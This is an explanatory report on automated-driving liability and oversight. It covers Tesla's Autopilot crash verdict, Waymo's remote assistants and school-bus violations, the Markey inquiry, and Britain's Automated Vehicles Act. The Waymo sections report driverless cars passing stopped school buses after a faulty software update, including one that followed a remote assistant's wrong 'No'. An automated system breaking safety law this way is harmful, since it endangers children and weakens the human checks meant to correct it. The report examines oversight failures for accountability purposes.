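Tesla's Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with cruise control that kept a safe distance from the car ahead. It was a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road. Whenever a driver switched on Autosteer, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver". But the software let drivers use it on ordinary country roads.

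George McGee was using Autopilot on one such road on 25 April 2019. It limited the car's speed there to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

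McGee agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at that speed. He knew the car would not stop for signs and that driving safely was his responsibility. But he believed Autopilot would stop for a parked car.

Before the crash, McGee's car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. After a strikeout, he would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and switch Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's system recorded this behaviour but did little to restrict his use of Autopilot.

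### How the jury divided the fault

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads Tesla had not intended it for, did too little to make drivers pay attention, and did not brake for obstacles outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Such trials are rare because courts dismiss many lawsuits over Tesla crashes and the company settles others (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, for example, Tesla settled a case about a driver who died when his car hit a fire engine, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to use Autopilot or seen its warnings (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury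 Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those figures imply total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

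### Tesla's argument and the appeal

Tesla (2025) argued in its motion against the verdict that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision. It added that any safety feature may encourage a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that large verdicts would discourage manufacturers from introducing new safety features.

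The fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator is a good answer to the complaint about braking, because a car that brakes while its driver is accelerating could cause other accidents. It is a weaker answer to the other two complaints. If the system had refused to steer on that road, or had locked McGee out after repeated strikeouts, he would have had to steer for himself and might have left the phone on the floor.

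The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot, and that people used phones at the wheel long before it existed. One of them, Mary Cummings, believed that he was relying on the car to make up for his inattention, but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" or the on-screen message confused drivers. McGee's own testimony that he expected the car to stop gave the jury better evidence that he was relying on it.

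The parties agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in its final five seconds. But over the previous three months, Tesla was better placed to prevent his misuse of Autopilot, because it controlled the software that let him switch the system back on. Dividing fault between them is therefore reasonable, though the exact percentages are a matter of judgement.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argues that the law should not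 require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

The possible rulings would leave Tesla owing very different sums, before interest.

| Ruling on appeal | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The verdict stands | About $243 million |
| Punitive damages fall to three times the compensation | About $170 million |
| Punitive damages fall to the same amount as the compensation | About $85 million |
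| No punitive damages | About $43 million |
| Tesla wins outright | Nothing |

Punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. A lawyer for the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that they have no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because a company can cause a third of the harm and still have acted recklessly. Tesla has a better argument based on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Tesla considers the evidence in the two cases essentially the same, and federal courts generally have to follow state courts on questions of state law.

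### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

The NTSB attributed Vasquez's distraction to *automation complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. In one experiment the board cited, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 1993). The volunteers were supposed to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability varied during the session, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

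Volunteers did much better when watching for engine faults was their only task. A Level 2 driver also has nothing to do except watch, but can easily take on a second task, such as finding a phone. The experiment may also understate the problem on the road, because its automation failed far more often than a car that drives for weeks without a serious mistake.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed drivers for four weeks in a field trial. Ten of them had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using this feature as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten people are too few for a precise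 estimate, and not every glance away is dangerous. But the change over the month suggests that manufacturers can learn little from a short test drive about how owners will behave later.

### Cameras that watch the driver

McGee's Tesla measured his attention by whether he had his hands on the wheel. A driver can hold the wheel while looking at the floor, so a camera that tracks the eyes is a more direct measure of whether he is watching the road. Its usefulness depends on how quickly the car reacts when the driver looks away. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact, and the car had to start braking fully about two seconds before impact. A warning three seconds after she looked down would have left her roughly one second to look up, understand the situation and brake, and a warning after five seconds would have come too late.

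Earlier warnings might have helped more than the last one. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. If the car had responded to each of them, and then alerted a supervisor or refused to continue in automated mode, there would have been several chances to stop the behaviour before Herzberg stepped into the road. When Uber resumed testing, it added real-time monitoring of operators' attention and put a second employee back in each car.

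Most carmakers had not reached that standard by March 2024, when the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems. It looked at how well the systems monitored drivers, how they escalated warnings and whether they locked out people who ignored them. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including Tesla's. The IIHS assessed features, not crash rates, so its ratings cannot show how many lives a better camera would save. Constant monitoring annoys careful drivers when it gives false warnings, and some people will object to a camera pointed at them.

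### What a recall changed

After a long investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The system felt capable and was easy to switch on, which encouraged drivers to trust it more than its safeguards justified. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent and temporarily suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

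Cummings testified that this suspension would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. That is plausible, given McGee's 23 strikeouts. But Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of roads it was designed for, a safeguard the NTSB had recommended in 2017 after an earlier death.

NHTSA opened a second investigation to find out whether the recall had worked, and noted 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. In 14 of them, the car had hit something in front of it or the driver had switched Autopilot off by accident. The recall therefore did not end such crashes, but to find out whether it made them rarer, NHTSA would need the number of crashes and the miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update. Tesla has the mileage data, so an independent measurement depends on its cooperation.

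### Names and what drivers believe

NHTSA also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading, because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other companies tended to use words such as "assist". In 2019 the IIHS surveyed about 2,000 American drivers, giving them only the names of five systems and not the brands. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Since the drivers knew nothing else about the systems, the name probably explains much of the difference.

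Owners have more information about a system than its name. In 2022 the IIHS asked roughly 600 regular users of three systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

| System | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|
| General Motors' Super Cruise | 53% |
| Tesla's Autopilot | 42% |
| Nissan's ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

All three required the driver to watch the road. Super Cruise scored highest despite its more modest name and its eye-tracking camera, perhaps because it let people drive without holding the wheel. Evidently, advertising and the experience of a car that usually drives without trouble influence owners too, not just the name. Owners may also be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without believing that it is. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Even 7% is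 worrying if those drivers act on their belief.

Tesla also made stronger claims than the name Autopilot implied. It stated in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the Key Largo crash, Elon Musk, the chief executive, compared drivers to lift operators and predicted that, probably within about a year, human intervention would make cars less safe. Autopilot did not stop for stop signs, and Tesla's own manual called for a fully attentive driver, though Musk's prediction may be true of a car that makes far fewer mistakes than its driver. McGee did not think Musk's claims had influenced his decision to buy the car, although he had probably watched online videos about it, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

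The effect of a claim is also in dispute in a lawsuit by buyers who accuse Tesla of false promises about "self-driving". Tesla wants the Ninth Circuit appeals court to stop them suing as a group, arguing that nothing proves they all saw the disputed statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

A regulator can act on a misleading name without proving that it caused a particular crash. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of deceptive marketing over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", a more advanced package that still required supervision. An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its use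 of "Autopilot" or face the sales suspension. Claims Journal reported in February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and avoided the sales suspension. Tesla had already renamed the more advanced package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

California got clearer names without stopping any sales, but the process took more than three years. Britain has gone further and made some misleading marketing of this kind a criminal offence. Neither approach changes what owners learn from months of uneventful driving, so clear names are better as a supplement to monitoring than as a substitute.

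### What Tesla requires of drivers

At the start of 2026, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was still a Level 2 system under Tesla's terms for private owners. It could steer, brake, change lanes and respond to traffic lights on city streets, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, and remained responsible for the car. A camera above the mirror checked the driver's attention. If it could see that the driver was looking ahead, the car generally did not prompt the driver to hold the wheel. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings temporarily lost access to the system.

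A Tesla software update can change how strictly the car enforces these rules, but it doesn't change the driver's legal duties. In December 2025 Musk wrote that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic, although most American states ban texting while driving. An owner in late 2026 should check the manual for the installed version and should not take the lack of a warning as permission to look away.

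## Waymo's remote assistants and the Austin school bus

A Tesla owner has to watch the road, but Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 of these cars, which it classes as Level 4 on the SAE scale, and they provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six American cities. A human *remote assistant* answers questions sent by a car or suggests a path, but does not normally steer or brake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo drove past a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

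### How a car without a driver gets help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car may send an assistant a request to confirm which lane the cones close. The assistant can then watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected.

| What the assistant does | Example |
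|---|---|
| Checks the cabin | Confirms whether the car is empty or needs cleaning |
| Answers a question about the road | Identifies the lane that the cones close |
| Chooses a lane | Tells the car to use a particular lane |
| Proposes a path | Suggests using a private driveway to make room for a truck |

The car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who was investigating the industry, Waymo said the software requests help in ambiguous situations, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without it. An answer takes seconds, and by then the software has usually resolved the question. It can also reject the advice. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over.

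Assistants wait in a pool between requests and help whichever car needs it, rather than watching particular cars. Nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours, as Uber's operator in Tempe had to. But an assistant has only seconds to understand a scene they have not been following, which is another of the problems that Bainbridge described. Waymo assesses assistants on speed as well as accuracy, which gives them a reason to hurry.

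The car's software checks what the remote assistant proposes, which reverses the roles in most of the other cases. The arrangement is neither a human in the loop nor a human on the loop, because the car can act without the assistant's approval and nobody monitors it continuously.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states the company's view of the assistant's role in its title. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, is unconvinced. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* points out that software can be "in charge" of driving while a person still performs part of it. This matters because someone who drives may need a licence and may be responsible for a traffic offence. An assistant who identifies a closed lane is clearly giving information, but one who draws a path for the car to follow is closer to driving, even if the software decides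 when it is safe to move.

### What happened on 12 January 2026

Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a road with two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account, based on video:

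1. The westbound bus flashes its red lights and extends two stop arms.
2. An empty Waymo, travelling east, stops for the bus. It is the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars pass the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
4. The Waymo sends a request to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passes, in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo.
6. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
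7. The Waymo drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out. The car behind it follows.

Nobody was hurt, and the Waymo behaved no worse than the five human drivers who broke the same law in the same few moments. But it had already stopped, and would probably have stayed stopped if the assistant had answered correctly or if Waymo had programmed it to wait.

The investigators have not explained why the assistant answered "No." The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights, or may have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the bus was not loading. The wording could also have contributed, because the request combined two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The case was still open in September 2026, and the board had not yet determined a probable cause.

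### Why the car followed a wrong answer

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. Waymo's statement that its system *can* reject advice is consistent with what happened, but that ability offers less protection than it seems to.

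Waymo wrote in its letter that it designed the software to reject unsafe paths and tests this ability before every release. In its example, an assistant suggested a path and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist, but the road beside a stopped school bus can look clear when the car starts to move, and the main danger is that a child may step out a moment later. The software also presumably requested help because it had low confidence in its reading of the signals. If so, it had little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer.

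Waymo could reduce this risk by adding a safeguard for when an assistant says the signals are off. If that answer is wrong, the car may hit a child, whereas wrongly confirming that the signals are on only makes the car wait longer than necessary. The software could require a second assistant to confirm a "No", much as the AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match, or it could keep the car still until the bus drives away. Either rule would sometimes leave a Waymo blocking traffic beside a parked bus, but that seems a minor drawback.

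Waymo says it immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That is reasonable, because the assistant had cameras and a rewind function and still gave the wrong answer. But Waymo wrote the question, set the targets for handling time and allowed one person's answer to settle the matter. Retraining one employee in Michigan would change none of that, and blaming the incident only on the assistant's "No" would create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

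### The software fault behind the earlier violations

Waymo's cars had been illegally passing school buses since the previous September, and the company attributed the violations to software. Its recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), does not mention remote assistance.

Waymo programs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. This software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car could then drive on to clear the road, despite the rule that it stay stopped while children get on and off.

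A Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus on 22 September, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month after a media report of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency considered it highly likely that there had been other such incidents, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

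Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before formally recalling the software on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations, five of them in November after an earlier software update (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

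The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law. Waymo refused. The restriction would have covered only a few hours a day and would have ended once Waymo showed that the correction worked, although the company could argue that its cars were safer than the human drivers who would replace them.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been adequate. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's public schools had recorded six violations.

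The January incident suggests one way the correction could work as intended and still not prevent a violation. The new software keeps a car stopped for a school bus with active signals, but not if a remote assistant mistakenly reports that the signals are inactive. NHTSA has yet to determine how many of the later violations happened this way. If many did, Waymo needs to change the questions it asks assistants and how it uses their answers, but if few did, the software probably has another fault.

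In reply to the new inquiry, Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and citations miss some violations. For example, Waymo found the earliest violation it knows of through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it.

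### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's safety chief disclosed that some of its assistants worked in the Philippines. Markey's office published its findings on 31 March.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. It added that requests per mile had fallen.

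Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can receive. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. They work about 11,800 hours a week in total, which averages at most one minute and 45 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. The real average must be lower because assistants also wait for requests and deal with collisions. Waymo's cars therefore cannot have hidden human drivers. But if a typical request took 15 seconds, assistants could still handle an average of up to seven requests per ride.

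Waymo has a point about the raw number of help requests. A car that asks for help whenever it is slightly unsure may be safer than one that guesses, and publishing the number could lead companies to program their cars to guess. Regulators would learn more from how often the assistants' answers were wrong and how often the cars followed those wrong answers. Markey asked for a description of every crash or near miss involving an assistant, which would have provided some of this information. Waymo declined to answer that question as well, although it publishes its accounts of collisions.

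#### Assistants in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and no other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff. The assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars operate. Assistants in the United States handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and talking to the police.

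Markey objects that a foreign licence does not show that someone knows American traffic law, and that a hostile group could take over an overseas centre. The concern about licences is reasonable for questions that depend on a legal rule, such as when to stop for a school bus. But the assistant in the Austin case worked in Michigan, so basing assistants in the United States does not prevent such mistakes.

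On security, Waymo replies that it encrypts its communications and that its cars can refuse unsafe guidance. The Austin incident weakens the second claim. An intruder probably could not steer a Waymo into a wall, but might be able to cause traffic violations by sending the car false answers.

#### Delays

Markey's office also compared how long a signal takes to travel between car and assistant.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case |
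|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote *assistance*. Waymo compares its delays to the blink of an eye. At 30 mph, a car travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering the car remotely, but much less to an assistant who takes several seconds to answer, and hardly at all if the car is standing still, as it was in Austin.

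#### Tesla's remote driving

Delay matters most for Tesla, the only company that told Markey its staff could take direct control of a car on the road. Tesla runs a robotaxi service in Austin, separate from the driver-assistance system it sells to private owners. An assistant can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. In its letter, Tesla described this as a last resort for moving a car stuck in a bad position. Tesla did not disclose its delays. At 10 mph, a car would travel more than four feet in 300 milliseconds.

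Waymo has a tool that lets an assistant prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training. But avoiding remote driving has drawbacks too. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get into the car and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Slow remote driving might have cleared the road sooner, if an assistant had responded quickly.

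### Whether driverless cars crash less

Waymo's main argument for removing the driver is its crash record. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles but supports the same conclusion. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes in four cities, up to January 2025, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same places. They excluded motorways and adjusted the human figures for where in each city Waymo drives most and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92%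 fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance or to the choice of human benchmark. The researchers work for Waymo, but the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data. The human drivers in the comparison include those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

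Deaths are too rare for these figures to show much about them. Roughly 1.2 people die in American traffic for every 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be involved in only one or two deaths over 127 million miles.

The crash record also covers the whole service, including the assistants' help. It shows that Waymo's software and remote staff together do better than ordinary drivers, but not how the software would do alone or how much harm the assistants prevent or cause.

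These comparisons include school-bus violations only if they end in a crash. Averages can also hide the risk of a fault shared by every car in a fleet. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but Waymo's August 2025 release put the same fault into its whole driverless fleet within weeks. The company could then correct every car in 12 days, which nobody could do with 3,000 human drivers. A service can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still need a regulator that can act quickly on a single dangerous fault.

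Such cars can be hard to judge by individual incidents. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Many human drivers would have hit her harder, although a cautious one might have driven more slowly outside a school. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations.

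### Who answers for a traffic violation

Traffic law usually punishes the driver. Since 2017, Texas traffic law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as its operator, even when nobody is in the car. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so a citation in Austin goes to the company.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but had no way to ticket a car without a driver. Since 1 July 2026, California officers who see a violation have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may also tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.

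The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the problem cannot be fixed, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

A notice is therefore more like a defect report than a speeding ticket. That suits driverless cars, because a small fine would mean little to Alphabet, while losing a permit would stop the service. It also makes the company answerable whether its software or its assistant caused the violation, so the officer does not have to work out which. The weakness is that an officer has to observe the violation. The NTSB reconstructed the Austin incident from video, and a system that depends on police being present would probably miss many like it.

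The new rules require companies to test their vehicles with a safety driver and then without one (for at least 50,000 miles at each stage for cars), and to submit a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Particle News' *California will let police ticket driverless cars starting July 1* reports that emergency workers must be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds, that companies must clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, and that remote operators must meet California's licensing and training rules. The effect of the licensing rule on Waymo depends on whether the state accepts a Philippine licence.

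If a child had been hurt in Austin, the family would have had to seek compensation under ordinary state law. Like a hospital, Waymo would generally be liable for a negligent employee, and the family could also have argued that software that accepts a single wrong answer is defective. Waymo might dispute its liability for a mistake by an assistant in the Philippines, where it supervises staff through outside contractors, but it would still be responsible for the software.

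### Federal rules

American states decide who may drive, and they write most traffic law. NHTSA became involved with the school buses through its power over vehicle defects. When Markey reported in March 2026, no federal standard covered the qualifications, location or workload of remote assistants. Britain's new law provides for a licensed operator to take on such duties, and Germany requires a technical supervisor, but US federal law had no comparable role.

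NHTSA has set conditions on remote assistance in one case. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, needed an exemption from federal rules to run its purpose-built robotaxis. Zoox wrote to Markey that the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and includes requirements on training and reporting. The agency can therefore regulate remote assistance when a company needs its permission. Waymo adapts conventional cars with steering wheels and pedals, so it has not needed the same exemption.

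Companies otherwise set their own rules, which differ widely. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, gives its assistants 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's assistants typically spend seven and a half hours a day at their screens. An outside audit commissioned by Waymo in 2025 found that its programme followed the industry's own guidelines. The audit covered training and working practices, but Waymo's description of it does not include an error rate for the assistants' answers.

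Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants and announced that he was preparing a bill. The bill would set standards for assistants' location and qualifications and for signal delays, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo also wants a national law on driverless cars, though it describes the assistants' role as limited and supporting. Rules on location and delay would not have prevented the error in Austin, where an assistant in Michigan was advising a stationary car. Requiring companies to report wrong answers would be more useful, because regulators could then find out whether errors like that "No" are rare or common.

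## How Britain's Automated Vehicles Act assigns legal roles

Great Britain decided who would be legally responsible for a self-driving car before any company could sell one there. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024. Two years earlier, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official advisers on law reform, had made 75 recommendations. The Act requires a named company to take responsibility for each self-driving car once the transport secretary authorises it. Regulations must still supply much of the detail, and in early December 2026 the transport secretary could not yet authorise any car.

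### What counts as self-driving

A car must first pass the Act's "self-driving test". The maker must intend at least one feature to let the car travel autonomously, and the car must be able to do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This excludes every Level 2 car and any car that someone watches from a control room, ready to brake. A robotaxi could pass if its remote assistants only respond to its queries.

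The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in towns. The authorisation must specify those places and conditions, and how the user switches the feature on and off.

"Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Both definitions depend on what counts as acceptable, so the Act requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before the transport secretary can authorise a car.

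### Three legal roles

| Role | Who holds it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | A company, such as the carmaker or software developer | Makes sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test |
| User-in-charge | A person in the car who could take control but is not driving | Takes over when the car demands it, and keeps the duties that do not concern driving |
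| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A company that oversees journeys without a user-in-charge | Detects and responds to problems during the journey |

Both kinds of company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. A public register will list the self-driving entity for every authorised car, so the police will not have to work out whether the carmaker, the software developer or a supplier is responsible for a violation.

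A driverless taxi would need both a self-driving entity and a licensed operator. It will be a crime to use a car on the road with nobody able to control it and no licensed operator, punishable by up to life in prison if the car kills someone. The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties to regulations, which could cover the training and workload of remote staff.

The self-driving entity and the operator might blame each other. Suppose an operator's employee gave a car a wrong answer, as happened with the Waymo in Austin, and the car then broke a traffic law. The self-driving entity could still face a penalty unless the operator's breach of the licensing rules "wholly" caused the violation. That would be hard to argue if the entity's own software had accepted the answer.

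### One journey through the Act

In one hypothetical case, a woman takes the motorway from Leeds to London in a car with an authorised self-driving feature, and her legal position changes several times on the way.

| Stage | Can prosecutors charge her over how the car drives? | Who compensates an injured pedestrian or motorist? |
|---|---|---|
| She drives | Yes | Her insurer, if she was at fault |
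| The car drives itself | No | Her insurer, if the car caused the accident, whether or not anyone was at fault |
| The car demands that she take over, and she still has time | No | As above |
| She takes over | Yes, but not for the results of what the car did earlier if she drives properly | Her insurer, if she was at fault or the car had helped to cause the accident while driving itself |
| She does not respond in time | Yes, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response | Her insurer, without proof of fault if the car was still driving itself |

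The person in the driving seat is still the driver in law while the car drives itself, but the Act gives her immunity from offences arising from how it is driven, such as speeding, jumping a red light or dangerous driving. She must still have a licence, stay sober and awake, insure the car, keep it roadworthy, make sure that any children wear seat belts and not use a hand-held phone. If she climbs into the back seat, she keeps a driver's duties but appears to lose the immunity, because she can no longer take control.

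Near London, the car reaches the limit of its authorised area and issues a *transition demand*, an instruction to take over within a set time. The regulations must aim to ensure that she can perceive the demand, including if she has a disability, and that she has long enough to prepare and take control. Until the time runs out, the car must continue to drive safely and legally. When it runs out, the car must alert her again and, if she has done nothing, deal safely with the situation.

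Suppose a person takes over from the automated system just as the car is approaching a queue too fast, and it hits the vehicle in front. She has not committed an offence if the crash resulted from what the car did before she took over and she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. The Law Commissions had recommended a defence of this kind for the period immediately after a handover, according to the UK government's *Connected and Automated Mobility 2025*.

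If she ignores the demand, her immunity ends when the time runs out, even if she has not touched the wheel. She might then be held responsible if the car stops in a motorway lane because nobody took over. But if the car drove on at 70 mph instead of responding safely to her failure to take over, she would keep her immunity for what followed. The Act has no exception for someone who loses consciousness, although ordinary criminal law would probably give her a defence if she had no warning that she would faint.

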